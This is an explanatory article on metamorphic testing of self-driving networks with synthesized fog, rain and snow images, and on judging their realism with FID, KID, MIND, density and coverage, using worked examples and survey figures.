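# Measuring the realism of synthesized driving images: distributional metrics, human ratings and network behavior

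## What a synthesized driving image is for, and four questions to ask of it

Engineers make synthesized driving images by adding fog, rain or snow to a camera frame, rendering a road scene in a simulator, or generating one with a neural network. Then they run a self-driving car's perception or driving network on the images and look for mistakes. They do this mainly to save money. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepTest*, an early tool of this kind, that collecting labeled road footage by hand becomes prohibitively expensive as the number of driving conditions grows. But a mistake on a synthesized image counts against the network only if a car's camera could plausibly record such an image on the road, so testers need ways to measure plausibility.

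A network that steers from a single front camera receives a frame of a clear road and outputs a steering angle of, say, 3 degrees to the left. An engineer adds fog to the same frame and runs the network again. The road is the same, so the new angle should stay close to 3 degrees to the left. The clear frame is the source image, the foggy frame is the synthesized image, and the trained network, with its weights fixed, is the network under test.

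### Testing without a known answer

Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with a correct answer, which testers call the oracle. Steering has no convenient oracle, because nobody can write down the right angle for every possible frame and a car can safely take slightly different angles through the same bend. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation between outputs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) defines it as specifying how a given change to the input should affect the output, then checking that over several runs.

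*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who doesn't know the correct value of sin(x) can still check that sin(−x) equals −sin(x). If a program breaks this equality, it has a bug, whichever of the two values is wrong. The fog test similarly checks that the steering stays the same when the weather changes but the road does not.

Exact equality would be too strict for steering, so both tools allow some slack. Zhang and colleagues count an inconsistency when the angles for the source image and the synthesized image differ by more than a chosen bound, such as 10 degrees. Tian and colleagues bring in the angle that the human driver chose:

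$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human label for source image *i*, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle on the altered version, and $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The rule therefore allows the network's squared error on a foggy frame to be up to λ times its usual value. A small λ produces false alarms, and a large one misses real faults. In the experiments, the images that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for the matching source images. Some gap was bound to appear, because the rule selects images with large errors.

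All of this assumes that the fog image shows the same road in weather that could occur. Suppose the fog filter smears gray over the lane marking or leaves a hard bright edge across the sky. The network swerves and breaks the rule, but the engineer learns nothing about driving in fog. Zhang and colleagues criticize DeepTest's images for this reason, since a tester using unrealistic inputs cannot tell a flaw in the network from a flaw in the test. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call such results false alarms, because engineers end up investigating artifacts of the simulation. They also describe the opposite error, false confidence. If the synthesized fog is gentler than real fog, the network passes and the fault stays hidden.

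### Networks, generators and features

The steering network in the example is a regressor, which turns an image into a number. Tian and colleagues tested three regressors, named Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that all finished high in a public contest run by the online school Udacity. Object detectors and segmenters also matter for driving. A detector draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and signs and labels each box. A segmenter assigns every pixel to a class such as road, sidewalk or sky. The metamorphic rule depends on the task. In light fog, the detector should still find the same cars, and the segmenter should still mark the same road area.

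Many synthesized images come from image-to-image translation, in which a network converts a picture from one domain (sunny) to another (snowy) and is meant to keep the content. Some translators use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other pushes the generator toward pictures that pass as real. Diffusion models instead learn to remove noise from an image step by step, and a text prompt or an outline of the scene can guide the removal. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 studies and found diffusion models in 28 and GAN-based models in 16, though many of those generate vehicle paths, not pictures.

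Most measures of realism use image features instead of pixels. The early layers of a trained vision network respond to edges, and the deeper layers respond to objects such as stop signs. The features are the list of numbers that a deep layer outputs. Two images with similar content tend to have similar features even when their pixels differ. A pretrained network used only to produce features is called a feature extractor. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the best-known score of this type, compares the means and covariances of the features in two sets of images.

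Researchers usually report how well such a score predicts something about driving as a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 to 1. At 1 the two quantities rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and near 0 there is no steady trend. Spearman's version uses only the rank order of the values. Tian and colleagues computed it between steering angle and the share of a network's neurons that an image activates, and got 0.78 for Epoch and −0.10 for Chauffeur. Both results were extremely statistically significant, but a correlation of −0.10 means that one ranking accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in the other. With enough images almost any association is statistically significant, so the size of the coefficient matters more than its significance.

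### Four questions that come apart

"Is this fog image good enough?" bundles together several questions, and an image can pass one of them and fail another.

Does the image look real? Realism is how much the image resembles a photograph taken by a car's camera. Most people mean realism when they call a test image good, and generators are trained to produce it.

Is the image valid? In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compare automated validity checks with human judgments. They define a valid input as one that human experts recognize as part of the network's input domain, "an input to which a human can confidently assign a label". The definition is needed because a network produces an output even for inputs outside that domain. A classifier of animal pictures, given a picture of a car, still returns the name of an animal. Riccio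 and Tonella add in a footnote that realism and validity differ, since a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognizable as an animal.

Driving has easy equivalents. Lay a flat gray veil over the clear frame, equally thick on the nearest patch of road and at the horizon. Nobody would take it for a photograph, but anybody could say which way to steer, so the image is valid and unrealistic. Now generate fog so dense that the frame shows only gray and a faint glow of headlights. Real cameras do take such pictures. No one can tell from this one where the road goes, so it is realistic and, for a steering network, invalid. (Riccio and Tonella studied classifiers, whose labels are categories. For steering, "confidently assign a label" has to mean naming an angle within some tolerance, and the tester has to choose the tolerance.)

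Does the image keep its label? A valid image has some correct answer, but to keep its label it must have the same correct answer as the source image. Tian and colleagues encountered this problem with rotation. A person can still read the road in a frame rotated by 30 degrees, but the correct steering angle may have changed. They therefore reported faults only for transformations that left the network's average error close to its error on the source images. This filter would also discard a kind of weather that makes the network fail on nearly every frame, because those failures raise the average error too.

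Label preservation also depends on the task. If a snow generator erases a parked car from the roadside, the image may look completely real and the correct steering angle may be unchanged. But the correct output for an object detector has changed, so it is not an error if the detector no longer reports the car.

Does the network respond as it would to the real scene? Behavioral agreement compares the network's output on the synthesized fog image with its output on a photograph taken from the same viewpoint in real fog. The metamorphic rule instead compares its outputs on the synthesized fog image and the clear image. If the network swerves in both real and synthesized fog but not on the clear image, it breaks the metamorphic rule while behavioral agreement holds. This is the most useful result a tester can get, because it shows that the fault also occurs in real fog.

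An image could pass on realism, validity and label and still fail on this question. A generator might leave a faint regular texture that no viewer notices but that shifts the steering output by several degrees. The crude gray veil might do better if the network relies mainly on lane edges close to the car and the veil dims those about as much as real fog does. Detecting either effect requires the real foggy photograph, because looking at the two synthesized images would not reveal it, and testers often use synthesis because they don't have that photograph.

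### How DeepRoad argued for its images

The argument over realism in this field goes back at least to DeepRoad. DeepTest had made its fog and rain by combining Adobe Photoshop filters, and Tian and colleagues described the effects as realistic. Half a year later, Zhang and colleagues disagreed in DeepRoad. They wrote that the fog looked like a dimmed copy of the original image mixed with scrambled smoke, and that the rain was a group of lines drawn over the picture, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. The conference version, published in September 2018, adds that real fog, unlike DeepTest's, varies in density with depth in the scene.

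Their remedy was UNIT, a GAN-based image translator. They trained it on sunny Udacity footage and on YouTube video frames, 1,000 of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain. UNIT encodes sunny and snowy images into one shared code, so it can decode a sunny frame as a snowy one without training on matched pairs. According to the preprint, the results "can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones".

Zhang and colleagues supported that claim with pictures. They printed YouTube screenshots as a standard of comparison, then source images beside their generated versions, and left readers to judge. They ran no rating study and computed no distance between image sets. They call the approach "less objective", admit that they lack a good standard for realism, and cite work showing that the Inception Score, then a common automatic measure, gives no useful guidance for comparing generators. They also warn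 that UNIT may drop trees or cars from a scene, which is a failure of label preservation and would undermine the metamorphic rule.

DeepRoad includes an automatic check that rejects images whose features lie too far from those of the training images. At one threshold it rejected all the rainy images, 85 percent of the snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones. All of these were real photographs, and a person could presumably steer by most of them. "Invalid" here means "unlike the training data", which is very different from what Riccio and Tonella mean by the word. Zhang and colleagues did not run the check on their synthesized images.

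On generated rain, with a bound of 10 degrees, DeepRoad flagged 710 frames for Chauffeur and 656 for Rwightman. With a bound of 40 degrees, the counts fell to 71 and 0. For a third model, Autumn, the count was 5,279 at both bounds, so every flagged frame was off by more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it does not use earlier frames the way a recurrent network does. The result could be explained equally well by the way the rain was generated. Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, before it steers, and UNIT translates each frame separately. Rain texture that flickers from one frame to the next could disrupt the flow even if every single picture looks fine. Side-by-side pictures cannot show whether the network is weak or the test is bad, which was the original complaint against DeepTest. The 2023 *Review of Validation and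 Verification* nonetheless credits DeepRoad with the better image transformations, though the translator has to be trained first.

### What testers measure now

Numerical scores have since become more common, though less than one might expect. In their August 2025 survey, Song and colleagues found more than 160 metrics across 91 studies, and researchers assessed realism more often than any other quality. Mostly they assessed the realism of vehicle paths, for example by measuring the distance between a generated trajectory and a recorded one. Only eight of the studies translate images from one domain to another. For image quality, Song and colleagues name one study that used FID, one that used structural similarity (SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure in two aligned images) and two that used peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of pixel error).

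A survey from 2026 casts a wider net. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and counted how many used each measure:

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy or rate | 30 |
| Average precision of detections | 27 |
| FID, KID or the video version of FID | 18 |
| SSIM | 15 |
| LPIPS, a distance between the features of two images | 12 |
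| PSNR | 11 |
| Visual inspection | 11 |
| Ratings on a Likert scale | 3 |
| Human or user studies | 2 |

The 235 studies include work on lidar, traffic models and vehicle dynamics, and only 56 target camera perception alone, so these figures are not shares of image studies. The difference in scope also means that the rise from one FID study to 18 does not show a trend. Still, visual inspection, which DeepRoad used in 2018, remains more common than structured human ratings. Only 61 of the 235 studies report metrics from more than one family (sensor or perception similarity, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). In the rest, readers cannot check whether images that scored well also made the car drive as it would in reality.

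SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS each compare an image with one reference. If that reference is the clear source image, adding fog worsens the score however real the fog looks, and an image with no fog gets the best possible score. These scores can indicate realism only when the reference is a real photograph of the same scene in the same weather.

The table below sorts the main measures by the question they address, with notes on how some measures address their question only indirectly.

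| Measure | Question it addresses | What one score covers |
|---|---|---|
| FID and Kernel Inception Distance (KID) | Realism | A set of images against a reference set of real ones |
| Density and coverage | Realism, and how much of the real variety the images reach | A set; density can also be read image by image |
| Out-of-distribution scores, including reconstruction error | Validity, indirectly, through unlikeness to the training data | One image |
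| SSIM, PSNR, LPIPS | Realism, if the reference is a matching real photograph | One pair of images |
| Human ratings of realism | Realism | One image |
| Human labeling, with a report of confidence | Validity; also label preservation, if the source image has a label | One image |
| Semantic validator, which compares the segmented road or objects before and after the change | Label preservation | One image and its source |
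| Difference in steering angle, or detection agreement, on a matched pair | Behavioral agreement | One real and one synthesized image of the same scene |

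## Comparing two sets of images with FID and related distances

FID compares two sets of images, so it cannot score a single frame. Evaluating synthesized fog requires a few thousand synthesized frames and a reference set of real photographs. The result is a single number, and a value of 20 may be excellent or poor depending on the number of images, the network used to extract features and the choice of reference photographs.

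### From images to a number

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the reference set: real photographs that show what the synthesized images are supposed to look like.
2. Match the two sets in resolution, cropping and file format.
3. Run every image through the feature extractor and record the output of one layer. The standard choice is Inception-v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, whose last pooling layer gives 2,048 numbers per image.
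4. For each set, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features.
5. Compute the distance from the two lists of means and the two covariance matrices.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on other random subsets of the same size, and report the average and the spread.

Matching the file formats of the two image sets changes their FID. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) cites earlier work in which the resizing method and JPEG compression moved FID by about as much as the gains reported in papers on new generators. Simulator frames often have no JPEG compression and camera frames often do, so unless the formats are matched, part of the FID reflects this difference. Part of it also reflects the car's hood if a strip of it is visible along the bottom of the images in only one set. The standard software also shrinks each image to 299 by 299 pixels, so distant lane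 markings in a wide frame may vanish before the image reaches the feature extractor.

When resampling driving footage, it is safer to draw whole drives than single frames, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. It is also better to draw without replacement, because duplicates reduce the number of distinct images, which raises FID.

### The formula, with two small examples

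$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here *r* stands for real and *s* for synthesized. The vector μ holds the mean of each feature, so the first term is the squared straight-line distance between the centers of the two sets. The matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances of pairs elsewhere. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term measures how differently the two sets spread around their centers, and it is zero if the two covariance matrices are equal. If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets' standard deviations for each feature.

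*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that if both sets of features followed Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, FID would be the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between them. This is the smallest possible average squared length of the moves that would turn one set of points into the other. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, but researchers apply the formula anyway, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a "computationally cheap Gaussian proxy".

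In a simple example, the extractor has only two features, which are uncorrelated. The real images have means (0, 0) and standard deviations (1, 1), and the synthesized images have means (1, 0) and standard deviations (1, 2). The first term of FID is 1² + 0² = 1 and the second is (1 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 1, so FID is 2. A second synthesized set has standard deviations that match those of the real images, but its mean is shifted by √2 along the first feature. The first term is then 2 and the second is 0, so FID is again 2. If the first feature tracked brightness and the second contrast, the first set would be too bright and too varied in contrast, while the second would only be too bright, by a larger amount. FID does not distinguish these faults, although an engineer would repair them differently.

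The means and covariances used to compute FID can also show how two sets of images differ. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up exactly to FID. They compared images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and got an FID of 14.6. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24 percent of it, and along that direction the generated images had shifted toward simple pictures of one subject. The next direction, which they linked to brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor scenes, accounted for 3.8 percent. There the means matched, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. The descriptions of the directions are less exact than the calculation. The brightness-and-weather description reproduced its direction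 with a cosine similarity of only 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. Still, the same calculation on fog images could reveal that a filter makes every frame equally foggy.

The second small example has one feature and 1,000 images. The synthesized set matches the real one (mean 0, standard deviation 1), except that a generator fault has moved one image from the mean to 10 standard deviations away. This shifts the set's mean by 10/1,000 = 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to FID. The variance grows from 1 to about 1.1, so the standard deviation grows to about 1.049, which adds 0.0024. FID rises by about 0.0025. Two random samples of 1,000 real images would typically differ by about 0.003 on a bell-shaped feature, so this rise can't be distinguished from sampling noise. A low FID therefore doesn't show that any single test image is realistic. This is a serious limitation for metamorphic testing, which flags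 individual frames, because the frames that make a network swerve may well be the damaged ones.

FID can also mislead when comparing whole sets, because it is zero for any two sets whose features have the same mean and covariance. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their features matched the mean and covariance of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images are unrecognizable, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs. The small sample explains part of this difference, since the real photographs had sampling error and the noise images had been tuned to the reference. In a larger trial, Chen compared real features from CIFAR, a set of small photographs, with artificial two-peaked features that had the same mean and covariance. At 25,000 samples, FID was 2.00 for the artificial features and 1.99 for the real ones.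 Ordinary fog filters are unlikely to produce a misleadingly low FID in this way by accident, but the risk is greater for generators trained or tuned to lower FID.

### KID and newer relatives

Kernel Inception Distance drops the bell-shaped assumption. It uses a kernel, a function *k* that takes the features of two images and returns a similarity score. For *m* real images with features *x* and *n* synthesized images with features *y*:

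$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The usual kernel is $k(x,y) = (x \cdot y/d + 1)^3$, where *d* is the number of features. KID adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity across the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. KID is the square of a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), computed with this kernel.

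The sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate unbiased. Averaged over many samples, it equals the true value whatever the sample size, though a single estimate can fall below zero by chance. The estimate can still be noisy. In simulations with 100 features and 100 samples per set, Chen shrank the spread of one set by 5 to 25 percent, and a test based on KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time. Fog that is too uniform from frame to frame could be an error of this kind. KID also cannot distinguish distributions that agree in their means, covariances and third-order statistics.

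Other variants change the feature extractor. The Fréchet formula works just as well on features from DINOv2, a network trained on photographs without labels. CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes MMD with a Gaussian kernel on features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, keep the Inception features but replace the Fréchet formula. They project the features onto a random direction, sort the projections of each set, and average the squared gaps between the two sorted lists. They repeat this for 100 to 1,000 directions and scale the average so it resembles FID. In their trials on small ImageNet pictures, MIND separated a diffusion model's images from real ones at 5,000 images per set, while FID needed more than 10,000. When they tested detection of slight blur, faint squares and a few foreign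 images mixed into the set, MMD did as well as MIND at 5,000 images or more, and FID did worse than both.

### Sample size and the floor

Two samples from the same set of photographs never have exactly the same means and covariances. Both terms of FID turn these chance differences into positive amounts, so they add up instead of canceling. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so there are many such differences. As Berthet and colleagues point out, the matrix is rank-deficient when there are no more images than features. The sample then shows no variation in some directions in which photographs do vary.

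Chen and colleagues found that for *n* images and *d* features, the upward bias is at worst proportional to *d*²/*n*, while the variance from sample to sample is of order *d*/*n* once *n* exceeds *d*. With thousands of features, most of the error can be bias. Repeating the calculation on resampled sets of the same size then gives values that cluster tightly around the wrong number, and a tester might easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

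The effect is large at the sample sizes testers use. In the CIFAR trial from *What FID Hides*, the FID between two sets of real images was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. Using 12.5 times as many images reduced the distance by a factor of about 12.2, close to the 12.5 expected if the bias is proportional to 1/*n*.

This bias is regular enough to be subtracted. FID∞, which Chong and Forsyth proposed in 2020, computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite one. Suppose FID is 20 at 2,000 images and 15 at 4,000. Doubling the number of images halves the bias, so the 5-point drop implies that 5 points of bias remain at 4,000 images and the corrected value is 10. The same calculation on the two CIFAR values gives about 0.05, close to the correct value of 0. Chen and colleagues extended the method with two estimators, VALE and RTD, which also remove smaller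 terms of the bias. On ImageNet with Inception features, VALE from 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID∞ from 50,000. Their proofs assume Gaussian features and a reference set whose statistics are known exactly. The second assumption fails for a driving team with 3,000 photographs of real fog, because the reference statistics then have sampling error as well as those of the synthesized images.

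Comparing scores only at equal sample sizes avoids much of the problem. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that FID from 25,000 images was 0.66 higher on average than FID from 50,000, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and that the ranking of the methods stayed the same. But equal sizes do not guarantee a correct ranking. Chen and colleagues cite an artificial example with 2,048 features in which FID consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples.

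These problems are worse for rare weather, where a team may have only 50 photographs of, say, snow at night. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with rare patient groups. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), cutting a group to 50 images inflated FID in all 32 cases, by a median of 29 percent, while KID stayed about the same. KID is therefore the safer choice for small sets, as long as the tester reports its spread.

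An FID is easier to interpret when compared with a floor, which is the FID between two halves of the real photographs, A and B. The synthesized images are then compared with A, using a set as large as B. Comparing them with all the real photographs instead would make the two FIDs depend on different sample sizes. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, divide the FID of the synthesized images by the floor. A ratio of 1 means that the synthesized images are as close to A as the real photographs in B are, and a ratio of 2 means that the distance is twice as large.

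In *Domain Adaptation of Synthetic Driving Datasets for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Mullick, Jain and colleagues (2023) translated Synscapes, a set of rendered street scenes, into the style of Cityscapes, a set of photographs from cities in Germany and neighboring countries. They compared 5,000 images per set at 256 by 512 pixels. Their own method trains a version of UNIT, the image translator used in DeepRoad, on real and rendered images with similar layouts.

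| Images compared with Cityscapes | FID | Ratio to floor |
|---|---|---|
| Other Cityscapes photographs (the floor) | 3.32 | 1.0 |
| Synscapes, translated by their method | 20.62 | 6.2 |
| Synscapes, translated by ordinary UNIT | 26.01 | 7.8 |
| Synscapes, translated by CycleGAN | 28.71 | 8.6 |
| Synscapes, translated by an autoencoder | 39.91 | 12.0 |
| Synscapes, untranslated | 43.44 | 13.1 |

The distance drops from 43.44 to 20.62, but comparison with the first row shows that even the best translation is still about six times as far from Cityscapes as other Cityscapes photographs are.

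The floor also depends on how the tester splits the real set. A random split of video frames puts near-duplicates in both parts, which makes the floor too low and every synthesized set look bad. A split by drive or by day includes the ordinary variation between outings, which the tester usually wants to allow for.

### The extractor and its layer

The same images can yield very different distances at different layers of one feature extractor. For *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System in CARLA* (2022), Pahk, Shim and colleagues photographed a test track in Daegu, South Korea, and rebuilt it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a GAN to translate the simulated frames into the style of the photographs. They computed FID between 6,929 photographs and roughly 5,500 simulated frames, before and after translation. They used a further 4,585 photographs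 to set a floor, the FID between two sets of real images.

They did this for four sizes of feature vector. They call this setting "dimensionality", but in pytorch-fid, the program they cite, each size comes from a different Inception layer, from an early pooling layer (64 features) to the last one (2,048). The final column below shows the drop in FID divided by the largest possible drop, which is the starting value minus the floor.

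| Number of features | FID before translation | FID after | Real against real | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.34 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 84% |
| 192 | 24.10 | 4.67 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 768 | 2.05 | 1.17 | 0.15 | 46% |
| 2,048 | 321.97 | 240.80 | 86.50 | 34% |

The raw distances cannot be compared between rows because the features have different scales, so 2.05 in the third row is not a better result than 7.34 in the first. The share of the gap closed is more informative. The translation closed most of the gap in the early, edge-sensitive layers but only about a third of it in the deepest one, so quoting the top row alone would overstate the translator's performance.

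There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The GAN trained on the same 6,929 photographs that make up the reference set, which probably lowers the scores after translation. The floor of 86.50 is also very high next to the 3.32 of Mullick and colleagues, who used a similar number of images, so small samples alone can hardly explain it. Perhaps the extra photographs came from another run, with different light or another stretch of track, but Pahk and colleagues do not explain how they chose them.

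They also checked whether the extractor responds to features that matter for lane keeping. They recorded the same simulated drive with different lane markings, about 700 frames each time, and computed FID between the recordings. Widening the lines from 0.125 to 0.15 meters gave an FID of 3.36, and widening them to 0.2 meters gave 11.17. Replacing the sharpest paint texture with the faintest gave 85.14. The deepest layer of Inception therefore responds to lane paint, and the distance grows with the size of the change. Anyone adopting a new extractor for fog could run the same check with a series of known fog densities.

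This check is worthwhile because Inception learned its features by sorting ImageNet photographs into categories that have little to do with roads. Lee and Kim examined the direction that contributed third most to their COCO distance, and the best description they found was a cluster of food classes, including Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito.

Changing the extractor can reverse the ranking of two image sets. Yang and colleagues trained image generators directly to lower the Fréchet distance. One of them, trained on Inception features, reached an FID of 0.81, well below the 1.68 for real ImageNet validation photographs. Its ratio to the floor, the distance for those real photographs, was 0.48 on Inception features, 7.52 on DINOv2 features and 26.02 on features from SigLIP2, a network that links images and text. It therefore scored better than real photographs on Inception features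 but far worse on the other two. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for this kind of over-optimization, in which a generator improves quickly on the features it trained on and much more slowly on others. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) compares Fréchet distance with MMD on several extractors and finds that both depend so strongly on the extractor that it is hard to say whether either distance is inherently better.

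An extractor for single images is not enough for networks that use several frames at once, because still images cannot reveal flicker, which may have affected DeepRoad's rain. Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the same formula to features of short clips, usually from I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions. Lee and Kim blurred clips in a way that changed at every frame and measured how much of the resulting distance lay along the main direction of flicker and how much along the main direction of the blur itself. With I3D, the shares were 2 percent for flicker and 33 percent for blur. With VideoMAE-v2, a network trained on unlabeled video, they were 47 percent for flicker and 6 percent for blur. A low FVD from I3D is therefore weak evidence that synthesized rain is steady.

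### Real fog or clear weather as the reference

A test of whether synthesized fog looks like fog should use images of real fog as the reference set. If the reference images were fog-free, the filter that adds the least fog would score best, as it does with SSIM.

Photographs of real fog nearly always come from different roads than the source images, and FID includes that difference. If the source images show a Californian freeway and the fog photographs show Bavarian villages, even perfect synthetic fog would score badly. The obvious remedy is to pick source images and fog photographs from the same camera and similar roads. Where that is impossible, the tester can also compute the FID between the unaltered source images and the real fog photographs, and report how much of that distance the filter removes. The distance between the clear source images and clear photographs from the fog route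 gives a rough idea of how much of the FID is due to place alone.

The mix of content in the two sets must also match. If half of the real photographs show dense fog and every synthesized frame shows light fog, FID will be high even if each frame is flawless. Dufour and colleagues mention an earlier finding that matching the mix of ImageNet categories lowers FID without changing perceived quality. A tester who wants only dense fog, because the network might fail there, should also select only dense fog for the reference set.

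Which method gets the best FID can depend on the reference set, even when both candidate sets look sensible. Yurtsever, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Blending Generative Adversarial Image Synthesis with Rendering for Computer Graphics*, made street scenes in nine ways and scored them all against Cityscapes and against ADE20K, which also contains many other kinds of scene. Plain CARLA rendering came last both times, with 232 against Cityscapes and 361 against ADE20K. A method that blended CycleGAN images with rendered cars and lane markings came first on Cityscapes (176) and sixth on ADE20K (272). Images from a GAN that works from an outline of the scene, with no blending, came seventh on Cityscapes (208) and first on ADE20K (240). Cityscapes is clearly the better reference for a driving test, but the method that came first on it preserved the intended labels poorly, which FID does not measure.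 When a separate segmenter labeled that method's images, only 36 percent of the labels agreed with the intended layout, against 88 percent for the unblended GAN.

The effect of image quality on FID also depends on how varied the reference set is. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with 15 to 50 denoising steps, where more steps generally improve the individual picture. As the steps increased, FID fell when the reference was a set of faces but rose when it was COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet. Replacing FID with KID, or Inception with DINOv2, did not remove this dependence on the reference set. How tightly a reference set clusters in feature space accounted for about 71 percent of the differences in trend, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six sets. With the varied sets, FID tracked the generated images'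 coverage of the real variety more closely than their individual quality. Footage from one camera on one route is probably closer in variety to the face sets, and a collection from many cities and seasons is probably closer to COCO.

### Which distance to prefer

Researchers have not settled on a successor to FID, and most recent advice comes from work on general photographs, not driving scenes. Dufour and colleagues note that an earlier comparison recommended DINOv2 features. Yang and colleagues average the ratio to the floor over six extractors, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP, and say that even this average should not replace human evaluation. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of microscope images of tissue, also divides by each extractor's own floor, then uses how the extractors respond to known alterations to help choose among them. Lee and Pak recommend using a tightly clustered reference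 set, or else publishing a description of how the set is spread.

Dividing by the floor is the easiest of these suggestions to adopt and probably the most useful, because it takes only one extra calculation and reveals a bad choice of extractor or sample size. A team with 5,000 or more images per set could report the ratio for Inception, which allows comparison with older work, and for DINOv2, and investigate any disagreement between the two ratios. With fewer images, KID or MIND is a better main score than FID.

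Small differences in FID deserve little weight. Dufour and colleagues trained the same image generator 25 times with different random seeds and drew ten sets of images from each copy. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed generator, and they advise treating gaps below about 1.3 percent as inconclusive. An engineer checking one finished fog generator needs to account only for the variation from drawing new images, which was about 0.4 percent in their experiment. Showing that one way of training fog generators is better than another requires training several generators each way.

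## Scoring images by density and by distance from the training data

Two other types of scores focus more on individual images than FID and KID do. Density and coverage count how many real images lie near the synthesized ones in feature space. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores measure how much a single image differs from the training data.

### Density and coverage

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced density and coverage because FID does not distinguish images that look wrong from images that look right but are too similar to each other.

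As with FID, the tester begins by running all the images through a feature extractor. The next step is to draw a sphere around each real image that reaches its *k*-th nearest neighbor among the other real images. The spheres are small where real images crowd together and large where they are sparse. Density is the average number of spheres that a synthesized image lies in, divided by *k*. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one synthesized image. For *N* real images with spheres $B_i$ and *M* synthesized images with features $Y_j$:

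$$\mathrm{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[Y_j \in B_i] \qquad \mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i]$$

The symbol **1**[ ] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose the extractor has a single feature that tracks fog thickness, and five real photographs have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1, every sphere has radius 1, so the sphere around 3 runs from 2 to 4. A "uniform" filter gives all five synthesized frames the same thickness, 3.5. A "heavy" filter reproduces the variety of the real photographs but makes the fog in every frame 1.5 too thick.

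| Filter | Fog thickness of the five frames | FID | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Heavy | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 2.25 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

FID is the same for both filters, although the uniform filter mostly lacks variety and the heavy filter is only shifted. Density and coverage distinguish them. Each uniform frame lies in two spheres, those around 3 and 4, so density is 10/5 and coverage is 2/5. The heavy frames lie in 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 spheres, so density is 7/5, and they reach every sphere except the one around 1, so coverage is 4/5. The engineer can also use the counts for single frames, and should look first at the frame at 6.5 because it lies in no sphere.

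Density can exceed 1, as it does here, because frames in the crowded middle of the real set lie in many spheres. A value of 2 does not mean the frames are better than real photographs.

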